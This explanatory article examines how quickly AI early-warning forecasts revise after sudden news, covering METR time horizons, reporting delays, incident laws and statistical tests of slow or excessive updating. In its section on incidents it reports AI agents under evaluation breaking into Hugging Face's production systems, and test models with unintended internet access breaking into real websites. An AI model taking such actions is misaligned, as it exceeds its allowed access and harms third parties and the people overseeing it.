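# How quickly AI early-warning forecasts should react to sudden news

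## What an early-warning forecast is and why sudden news strains it

An early-warning forecast is a regularly revised estimate, given as a probability or a trend, that is meant to prompt action before a harm occurs. Weather services make these forecasts for storms, and health agencies for epidemics. For artificial intelligence, the harm might be a large cyberattack by AI agents or a system that its developers can no longer control. The estimate is often about something that comes before the harm, such as how capable the best models will be by a certain date. AI capabilities sometimes change a lot between revisions, which leaves the forecast out of date just when people need it.

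This happened to one survey while it was still open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public how capable the best AI model would be at the end of the year. The survey measured capability by time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, in this case 80%. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. On 8 May METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The median expert had forecast a rise of 1.9 hours over a little more than eight months, and 1.6 hours of that rise had appeared within 18 days of the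 survey opening.

The median may have been a sensible answer on 20 April, but it was a poor guide by mid-May. That matters more for an early-warning forecast than for a long-range one. The same survey asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive (roughly, an AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation). The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. People will judge such a long-range forecast only by its final accuracy, because once the year is known, few will care whether the panel settled on it in March or June. An early-warning forecast has to be right while there is still time to act, so when it is revised matters as much as its final value.

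An early-warning forecast also needs someone who will act on it. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the official who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025 proposed a government council that would meet weekly to examine AI incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Its assessment would go to a single White House official with the authority to order more testing or convene an emergency response. The weekly meetings would allow regular revision, and the White House official's authority would link the assessment to action. Adding numerical forecasts would create a record that outsiders could later check.

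### Two scales of AI ability

Many forecasts about AI progress refer to one of two scales, and each has weaknesses that matter when a new figure looks startling.

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon in the same way. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long an agent can work alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

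*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the newest models' horizon had reached about a human work week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

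Equal multiples on this scale are not equal increases in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

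The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a single scale of model ability built from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. One benchmark is informative only for a short while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks using a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability score, like a chess rating, and each benchmark a difficulty score. Two AI models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee, including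 the two at the top of the index.

### Three kinds of shock

A shock is sudden news that should move a well-informed forecast by a large amount at once. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised its main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A week later Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster, and he strongly revised his forecast towards earlier automation of that research. Mowshowitz made only minor revisions because he had already made the major ones, and he pointed out that Anthropic had itself estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times some six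 weeks before. Careful readers can therefore differ on whether the same report is a shock, and grading a forecast's reaction requires first settling what its makers could have known the day before.

Three kinds of event cause shocks to AI forecasts. One is a *capability jump*, when a new model performs well above what the trend implied, as Mythos did. The news often comes in two parts, first the model's release and later its measurement. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR published its figure for the model eleven weeks later, on 3 February 2026.

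An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before the platform contained them. According to the Oman Observer, OpenAI took several days to realise the agents were its own. During those days, a forecaster could have known about the intrusion without knowing that it was relevant to AI risk.

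A *disclosure* is news of something that happened earlier. METR's November assessment is one, because the acceleration it described had been under way inside Anthropic for months. Disclosures also tend to be partial. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outside forecasters therefore had to decide how far to trust a conclusion whose main support they could not see. Some disclosures reach people very late. In November, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, linked to a short report of a breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July. If a reader first heard of the breach there, their forecast had been missing that fact for more than three months, and reacting quickly in November could not undo the delay.

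### A jump in level and a change in rate

News that a model has beaten the trend can mean a one-off jump in ability or a faster rate of progress. A straight-line trend can be written as *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *y* is ability and *t* is time. A one-off jump raises *a*, so every later value is higher by the same amount. A faster rate raises *b*, so the gap from the old trend starts at zero and keeps growing.

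A forecast made in January 2026 shows how much depends on whether sudden news reflects a one-time jump or a faster trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra recounts that the best measured 50% time horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. If this was a jump, after which the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, 12 hours in early February would become about 35 by the end of December. If the pace between the two models was the new rate, a doubling about every two months, the horizon would reach around 500 hours by then. The November figure of about a work week is far closer to 35 hours, though it comes from a changed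 set of tasks.

A jump and a change in rate call for different detectors. A single measurement can reveal a jump if it lies further above the old trend line than measurement error would explain. Detecting a change in rate takes several measurements. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, against 6 points a year for models without that ability. If the faster rate now doubled, the extra gain in the first month would be little more than one point, while the interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is nearly seven points wide. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but a real acceleration may be more gradual than the sudden one they simulated.

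Both changes can also happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. On three of the measures, the best fit gave reasoning models a separate line that started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. The fourth showed no sign of acceleration.

Mythos was a harder case, because the evidence changed over the following months. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one high result might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer could not sustain. Anthropic's next public model seemed to support this explanation. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's finding that, on its own version of the ECI, Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the trend for its pre-Mythos models and within that trend's error bars. METR's November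 assessment then added internal models that the public had never seen. Mowshowitz argues that, with those models included, a single jump no longer explains the data. dprkay replotted the data and thought they fitted well with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one. A forecaster who could see only public models could reasonably have called Mythos a single jump all summer.

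### Lag and noise

Lag is the time between a shock and the moment the forecast fully reflects it. Some of it arises because people need to notice the news, believe it and revise their numbers. Evidence can also be slow to arrive. A METR measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models altogether. It therefore helps to state which event the lag is counted from. A forecaster who revised the morning after METR published its figure for Gemini 3 Pro had a lag of one day counted from that figure, but eleven weeks counted from the model's release.

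Noise is movement in a forecast that no real change in the evidence justifies. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published time horizons. A forecast tied mechanically to those figures would have included the mistake and then moved again when METR corrected it, even though the models had not changed. Individual horizons are also uncertain for other reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times, of a size that is plausible given the differences between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

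An error that affects all models alike largely cancels out when models are compared with each other. Even so, METR (2026) cautioned in January that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The Mythos result in May was about twice the earlier record, well beyond that range, so a forecaster had good reason to update on it. If the new figure had been 1.7 hours, it would have been better to leave the forecast alone. Updating immediately on every new figure shortens the lag but lets in more noise, including some false alarms.

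### Where the forecasts come from

Four kinds of source can supply an early-warning forecast.

In a *prediction market*, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a rough probability. In an early snapshot of one such market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, the price implied about a 15% chance of a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more. Financial markets also react to AI news, but turning a share price into the probability of a specific event takes a good deal of interpretation.

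*Crowds* are groups of forecasters whose separate probabilities a website or researcher combines. Some include superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of its superforecasters qualified through geopolitical questions. Crowds can also include AI forecasters, which are language models set to produce probabilities. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together.

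*Expert panels* survey the same specialists at intervals. They can gather reasons as well as numbers, but the published forecast doesn't change between surveys. *Statistical models* fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. Updating them takes new data but doesn't require anyone to change their mind, though somebody has to choose the curve.

### Why a good yearly score can hide a useless fortnight

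The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One can grade a forecast over a year by averaging its daily scores.

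In an invented case, two forecasters give the probability, every day for a year, that an AI system will cause a serious incident within the next 14 days. Sudden news breaks on day 200, and the incident happens on day 214, so the right answer was "yes" on 14 days and "no" on the other 351. One forecaster gives 2% every day and ignores the news. The other, jumpier forecaster gives 20% on ordinary days and goes to 80% as soon as the news breaks.

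| Forecaster | Ordinary days | After the shock | Brier score, whole year | Brier score, 14 days after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved | 2% | 2% | 0.037 | 0.960 |
| Jumpy | 20% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Over the year, the unmoved forecaster scores slightly better, despite giving no warning in the only two weeks when one could have helped. The Brier score is correct here, because 20% was too high on the other 351 days, and a forecast that is always somewhat high has drawbacks of its own. But 351 quiet days outweigh 14 urgent ones in any plain average, so anyone choosing a forecast for an alarm needs to see the score for the days after a shock separately.

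## How much delay a warning can afford

A forecast that moves on the day of the news can still come too late to help. Before anyone can revise it, somebody has to disclose the event and usually somebody has to measure it. Afterwards, someone must decide what to do and then do it. The total delay is a sum of five parts, *D* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄ + *d*₅:

- *d*₁, from the event to its disclosure
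- *d*₂, from disclosure to a measurement that people trust
- *d*₃, from the measurement to a revised forecast
- *d*₄, from the forecast to a decision
- *d*₅, from the decision to action that has an effect

A forecast's lag, counted from the disclosure, is *d*₂ + *d*₃. The forecaster can't control the other three parts of the delay, but they also use up the available time.

How large *D* can be depends on how fast AI ability grows. If the time horizon doubles every *T* months, then after *D* months the best models can do tasks 2^(*D*/*T*) times as long as when the event happened. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot METR replaced in November. At that rate, a 90-day delay gives a factor of about 1.7. With the 3.6 months that Faisal reported, also in November, the factor is about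 1.8.

| Delay before action starts | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 180 days | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

These factors apply to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A 90-day delay may therefore do much less harm where the danger depends on judgement.

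The formula can be rearranged to give the longest delay a warning can have and still arrive before the harm becomes feasible. If the alarm sounds at one time horizon and the harm becomes feasible at a horizon *k* times as long, the five links together can take at most *T* × log₂ *k*, where *T* is the doubling time. An alarm set at half the dangerous level (*k* = 2) leaves one doubling time, which is about 110 days at the November pace and would have been about 213 days at the older pace of seven months. An alarm set at two-thirds of the dangerous level leaves about 64 days at the November pace. Setting the alarm lower leaves more time but causes more false alarms.

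### Finding the longest link

Forecasters can find the longest step by taking a past event, noting the date each step ended, and recomputing the total delay with each step shortened in turn. Anthropic's second risk report, on the dangers of its own models, has an unusually complete set of dates. The report described the models as of 15 July 2026, and Anthropic published it on 14 August. METR published its review on 5 November. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast for AI that can replace human AI researchers to some time in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

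| Link | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| State of the models to public report | 15 July to 14 August | 30 |
| Public report to independent review | 14 August to 5 November | 83 |
| Review to revised forecast | 5 to 10 November | 5 |

The three links add up to 118 days. At a doubling every 3.6 months, models' time horizons would have become about 2.1 times as long over that period, before anyone had made a decision. If the forecasters had published within hours of METR, the factor would have fallen only to about 2.0. Halving the review time would have reduced it to 1.6. Lifland and colleagues accepted a risk of modelling errors in their post to publish it a few days sooner.

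The links overlapped a little, since METR's access to Anthropic's data began on 12 August, two days before the public report. The forecasters were also responding mainly to METR's companion assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, which came out on the same day as the review. The sum also leaves out the time before 15 July, though a model that existed on that date had reached its level of ability some time earlier.

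Reporting at regular intervals adds further delay. In its first *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months. If reports come out every six months, each a month after its cut-off, the public reads about an event about 121 days after it happens on average, and about seven months after if it happens just after a cut-off. With a three-month interval, the average drops to 76 days. A company can avoid this delay by announcing important findings separately, and Anthropic also publishes safety findings when it releases a model.

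For a public model, the first link is short, and the second often accounts for most of the delay. According to METR, the roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but it first has to get access to the model and find a software setup in which the model works well. During the runs, infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair. Afterwards, several people check suspicious runs for cheating. METR tested GPT-5 before its release, and its log dates that model's figure to 6 August 2025, a day before the launch. Claude Opus 4.6 got a figure about two weeks after release, and METR lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without one. Early access therefore saved more time than faster runs could have.

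Faster forecasting helps most where the source of the forecast is slow. A panel that answers questionnaires every three months adds an average of 45 days to *d*₃, a delay worth removing. Forecasters can also estimate a model's likely score from its release notes and predecessors before the measurement arrives, then correct the estimate later.

### How a tight budget delays measurement

Cost can also lengthen the second link, because the tasks that reveal dangerous ability are the most expensive to run. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how late an evaluator would notice that AI had crossed a threshold if it could not afford the full test.

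The simulation starts from METR's early data, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Bova projected this trend at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. At each date, an S-shaped logistic curve gives the chance that the best model succeeds at a task of a given difficulty. Difficulty, *x*, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of seconds a human needs for the task, so each extra unit doubles that time.

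Next comes cost. In the same data, doubling the human time roughly doubled the cost of having an AI attempt the task. Bova therefore set the cost of a task at 2^(*x*/*d*), with *d* close to 1. A full "gold standard" test covers everything from the easy end *b*, where the model succeeds 90% of the time, to the hard end *u*, where it succeeds 10% of the time. With *r* tasks per unit of difficulty, the total cost is

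*C* = (*r d* / ln 2) × (2^(*u*/*d*) − 2^(*b*/*d*)).

As models improve, the whole range moves towards harder tasks and the cost rises exponentially. If the budget *R* is smaller than *C*, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. The new upper end is the value of *u* at which the cost equals *R*:

*u*′ = *d* × log₂(*R* ln 2 / (*r d*) + 2^(*b*/*d*)).

Each step up in difficulty doubles the cost, so about half the money goes on the top step. Halving the budget removes roughly that step, and cutting it to a tenth removes about three.

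The simulated evaluator then draws tasks from the remaining range, lets the model attempt them, and estimates the model's ability in one of two ways. One is METR's logistic estimator, the curve fit METR uses for its published time horizons. The other, which Bova calls business as usual, is a weighted score that gives more points for success on harder tasks. In both cases, the threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours.

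A small invented example shows why the weighted score reacts late. A test has three levels, with difficulties of 18, 20 and 22, and success at each level earns that many points. A model exactly at the threshold succeeds 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, so it scores 16.2 + 10 + 2.2 = 28.4, and the evaluator sets the alarm there. If the money runs out and the hardest level is dropped, the same model scores 26.2 and the alarm doesn't sound. If its successors follow the same curve, the score returns to 28.4 only when the time horizon is about 24% longer, which takes about two months if the horizon doubles every seven months. If the middle level is dropped too, even a perfect model scores 18 and the alarm can never sound. When only the hardest level is missing, a logistic curve through the remaining points of 90% and 50% still crosses 50% at a difficulty of 20, so the other estimator gives the right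 answer on time.

Bova found both effects in the simulation. When the budget was much less than full, the weighted score detected the crossing late, and often failed to detect it at all before 2030. The logistic estimator had no such lag, even with a very tight budget. The reported lag is a median over only the runs that detected the crossing, so it leaves out the worst failures.

The result favours the logistic estimator partly because the simulated models were built to follow a logistic curve exactly. Real models may do worse on very long tasks than a curve fitted to shorter tasks would predict, and METR's warning about results above 16 hours shows that its estimator also needs hard tasks. The simulation's ability trend, which doubles every seven months, is also out of date. It put the 291-hour threshold in about 2029. Starting from tasks that take a work week in November 2026 and doubling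 every 3.6 months, models would reach the threshold in the autumn of 2027. Evaluators therefore have far less time to pay for and build the hard tasks than the simulation assumed.

### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in its August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, notes that models now passed nearly everything in the company's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic therefore had to judge from less direct evidence whether its models had crossed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

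The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 has two parts, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in its capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Second, it must be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than, say, more computing power. Because expected progress counts, a good forecast can trigger the threshold before a measurement does.

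Anthropic publicly judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also saw the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

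METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early-warning threshold should sit well below the point of danger. But the public did not learn until 113 days after 15 July that the alarm might already have been due. Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No one can measure research speed finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and an alarm that depends on the difference will sound late about as often as it sounds on time. A published probability that the models had crossed the threshold would have been more useful.

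By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, read the evidence as showing that the company had already met it.

A separate question is whether a factor of two is early enough. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) also set its warning at a factor of two, but for software progress alone, and put the danger at three times the 2020–23 pace. Because software is only one input to capabilities, Cotra estimates that software progress would have to reach about 2.5 to 3 times its old rate to double overall progress on its own. On that estimate, Anthropic's early-warning threshold is close to the point Forethought considered dangerous, though the two use different baselines.

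Forethought's proposal also shows how protection against false alarms uses up the allowable delay. To avoid reacting to a lucky streak, its warning requires three years' worth of progress at the old pace within 18 months. Suppose progress suddenly triples. After *t* months, the last 18 months contain 3*t* + (18 − *t*) months of old-pace progress, which reaches 36 only when *t* = 9, so the warning would come nine months after the dangerous pace began. For cases where AI is very likely the cause, the note allows a shorter test of one year's progress in six months, which would reduce the delay to three months. Forethought recognised that this warning would be too slow for a sudden acceleration and added a second, which tests whether AI can do many research tasks on its own.

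### What reporting laws require

Incident-reporting laws set an upper limit on part of the first link. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code of practice specifies two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. These rules may still change, so anyone who builds them into a system should check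 the current text.

All of these limits are much shorter than the 83 days of METR's review. But in most cases the laws apply only once harm has happened. An exception is that California treats a model deceiving its developer to evade controls as an incident, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts there only if it leads to death or injury. None of the three laws treats a jump in capability as an incident.

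The deadlines also start when the developer learns of the incident, so a 15-day deadline does not shorten the delay before discovery. Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites another case, in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

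Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. The EU Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. California's incident rules cover unreleased models, and large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests, so a public forecaster learns nothing from them. For example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. Outsiders know that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, because Anthropic chose to publish the results.

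### Whether speed is the real limit

The argument for putting speed first is that each delay does more harm as progress accelerates. Cotra argues that faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that were right, the 118 days in the Anthropic case would be about a third of the time left. Procedures designed for slower progress would also start to fail. Forethought warns that companies would have to repeat their tests more often and find quicker ways to get outside approval, and that whistleblowers might not have time to speak up. These arguments support shortening the whole chain, but a forecaster controls only one part of it.

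One can argue against this that outsiders mostly lack information, and that reacting faster to what they have would change little. The acceleration that Mowshowitz describes is clear only if unreleased models are counted, so a forecaster who updated instantly on every public release would still have missed it. Even the November disclosure left out most of the evidence, and by METR's own account readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic defends the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a real drawback of disclosure, and it suggests giving the full evidence to a few trusted reviewers before a public version is ready.

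Willingness to act may be an even tighter limit. When Anthropic raised its estimate of one major risk from "very low" to "low" in August, it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios. Mowshowitz expects that a company whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way round it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously risky model even if it has crossed no threshold. If he is right, the decision depends on the company's judgement at the time, and *d*₄ has no upper limit. A forecast that arrives a week sooner then helps only if it changes that judgement. Forethought proposes that companies commit in advance to pausing when the warning comes, unless protective measures are already in place. This would shorten the decision to almost nothing and move much of the work of *d*₅ to before the alarm.

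For outside forecasters, the dates in the Anthropic case support the second view, since 113 of the 118 days passed before METR's findings reached them. This is only one case, and the disclosure was voluntary. Inside a company, staff can see a new model's results on the day they come in, so *d*₁ is close to zero and the remaining time is spent interpreting the results and deciding what to do. An internal warning system therefore has much more to gain from a fast forecast than a public one does.

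## How to measure whether a forecast reacts too slowly or too much

To judge how a forecast reacted to a shock, an auditor compares the change it made with the change the news justified. Dated records show the actual change. To work out the justified change, the auditor has to estimate where the forecast should have gone. That estimate is the audit's benchmark (unrelated to the benchmarks that test AI models). Good benchmarks are hard to find for AI news, so this section first explains how the measures work when one is available.

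### The updating coefficient and the gap

Suppose a forecast puts the chance of a serious AI incident at 10%. News arrives that justifies 30%, and the forecaster moves to 18%. The updating coefficient is the share of the justified change that the forecast makes at once:

*λ* = (18 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.4.

The gap is the part of the justified change that is still missing, here 30 − 18 = 12 points. A forecaster who had jumped to 36% would have a coefficient of 1.3 and a gap of −6. The auditor should define "at once", for example as by the end of the first day, before looking at the data. With many shocks, the auditor can plot actual changes against justified ones, and the slope of the fitted line is the average coefficient.

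If the forecaster then closes a third of the remaining gap to 30% each day, the gap after *n* days is 12 × (2/3)^*n* points, and it halves about every 1.7 days (ln 2 / ln 1.5). The forecast rises from 18% to 22%, 24.7% and 26.4% over the next three days, and takes a week to come within a point of 30%. An alarm set at 25% would therefore sound three days late, and one set at 29% a week late.

Comparing changes in percentage points can mislead when forecasters start far apart. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If new evidence is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, both groups should multiply their odds by ten. That would take the first group to 71% and the second to only 1.2%, although both would have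 reacted fully. Each forecast therefore needs its own benchmark. Comparing changes in the logarithm of the odds makes the two groups comparable, but it also changes the coefficient (the move to 18% gives 0.50 on that scale), so auditors should say which scale they use.

### Whether the forecast catches up later

If the news really justified only 18%, the forecaster in the example made no mistake. Later movement can help to settle the matter. Drift is predictable later movement in the direction of a first, incomplete reaction, and the drift test checks whether the gap predicts it. The auditor collects many shocks and fits the line

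later change in the forecast = *a* + *ρ* × gap.

If a third of each gap closes every day, *ρ* is about 0.33 after one day and 0.94 after a week. If the forecasts were right and the benchmark was wrong, *ρ* should be near zero. But *ρ* is also near zero when a forecaster never corrects the mistake, so the test can confirm a slow reaction but can't rule one out.

Forecasts also move for good reason when further news arrives. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, therefore ran a second version of the test, which subtracts the benchmark's own later change. They call this version stronger, but a temporary error in the benchmark can make it show drift that did not happen. Suppose the benchmark wrongly jumps to 30% and returns to 18% the next day, while the forecast stays at 18%. Subtracting the benchmark's 12-point fall produces an apparent drift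 of 12 points, the whole gap between the two, although the forecast never moved. METR's statistical mistake, corrected in March 2026, could have caused such an error. It is safer to run both versions and conclude that a forecast was slow only if both show drift.

An older form of the test needs no benchmark. If every forecast contains all available information, one revision should not help to predict the next. The slow forecaster's revisions of 8, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 points break this rule. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 cases. A negative correlation would mean that forecasters partly reverse their revisions, which suggests overreaction or noise. Many AI questions have only a few revisions each, but Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality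 of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that pooling revisions across events can make the test more powerful.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models with a method that needs only two forecasts per question. They took each model's belief at the start and end of its reasoning and checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. It often did, and high beliefs tended to rise while low ones tended to fall. Models that showed more of this entrenchment were also less accurate on forecasting questions.

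These tests suit probabilities and averages, but AI surveys often publish medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a year-end time horizon of 20 hours and a 40% chance to one of 100 hours. The median is 20 hours. Once the true value is known, the median either stays at 20 or rises to 100, so its expected movement is upward even though the forecaster made no mistake. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking for the probability that the horizon will exceed a fixed threshold, such as 24 hours.

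### How much a rational forecast should move

A forecast can also move too much or too little over its whole life. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. It defines the uncertainty of a forecast *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The paper proves that for a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so total movement should on average equal the uncertainty of the opening forecast.

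The proof is short. Let *p* be today's forecast and *p*′ tomorrow's. The day's movement minus the day's fall in uncertainty simplifies as follows:

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

If a rational forecaster expected tomorrow's forecast to be higher or lower than today's, they would change today's. The expected value of *p* − *p*′ is therefore zero. Today's *p* is already fixed, so the expected value of the right-hand side is also zero. Adding up the days gives the result.

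*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) derives the same total from the variance of the outcome. A rational forecaster's revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*). This also means that, as long as opening forecasts are right on average, revisions that tend to continue in the same direction produce too little movement, and revisions that tend to reverse produce too much.

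A forecast that goes from 10% to 40%, 20%, 10% and finally 0% has a movement of 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.15, while its uncertainty falls by only 0.09. One such path proves nothing about the forecaster, because in the invented case below, a perfect forecaster takes this path 15% of the time.

| Path of the forecast | Chance of this path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 75% | 0.01 |
| 10%, 40%, 100% | 6.25% | 0.45 |
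| 10%, 40%, 20%, 100% | 2.08% | 0.77 |
| 10%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 100% | 1.67% | 0.95 |
| 10%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 15% | 0.15 |

The average movement, weighted by the probability of each path, is 0.09, although no single path has that exact movement. By Augenblick and Rabin's calculation, a single path for a question that opens at 10% is good evidence of irrational updating only if its movement exceeds 1.64. A single path can never show that a forecast moved too little.

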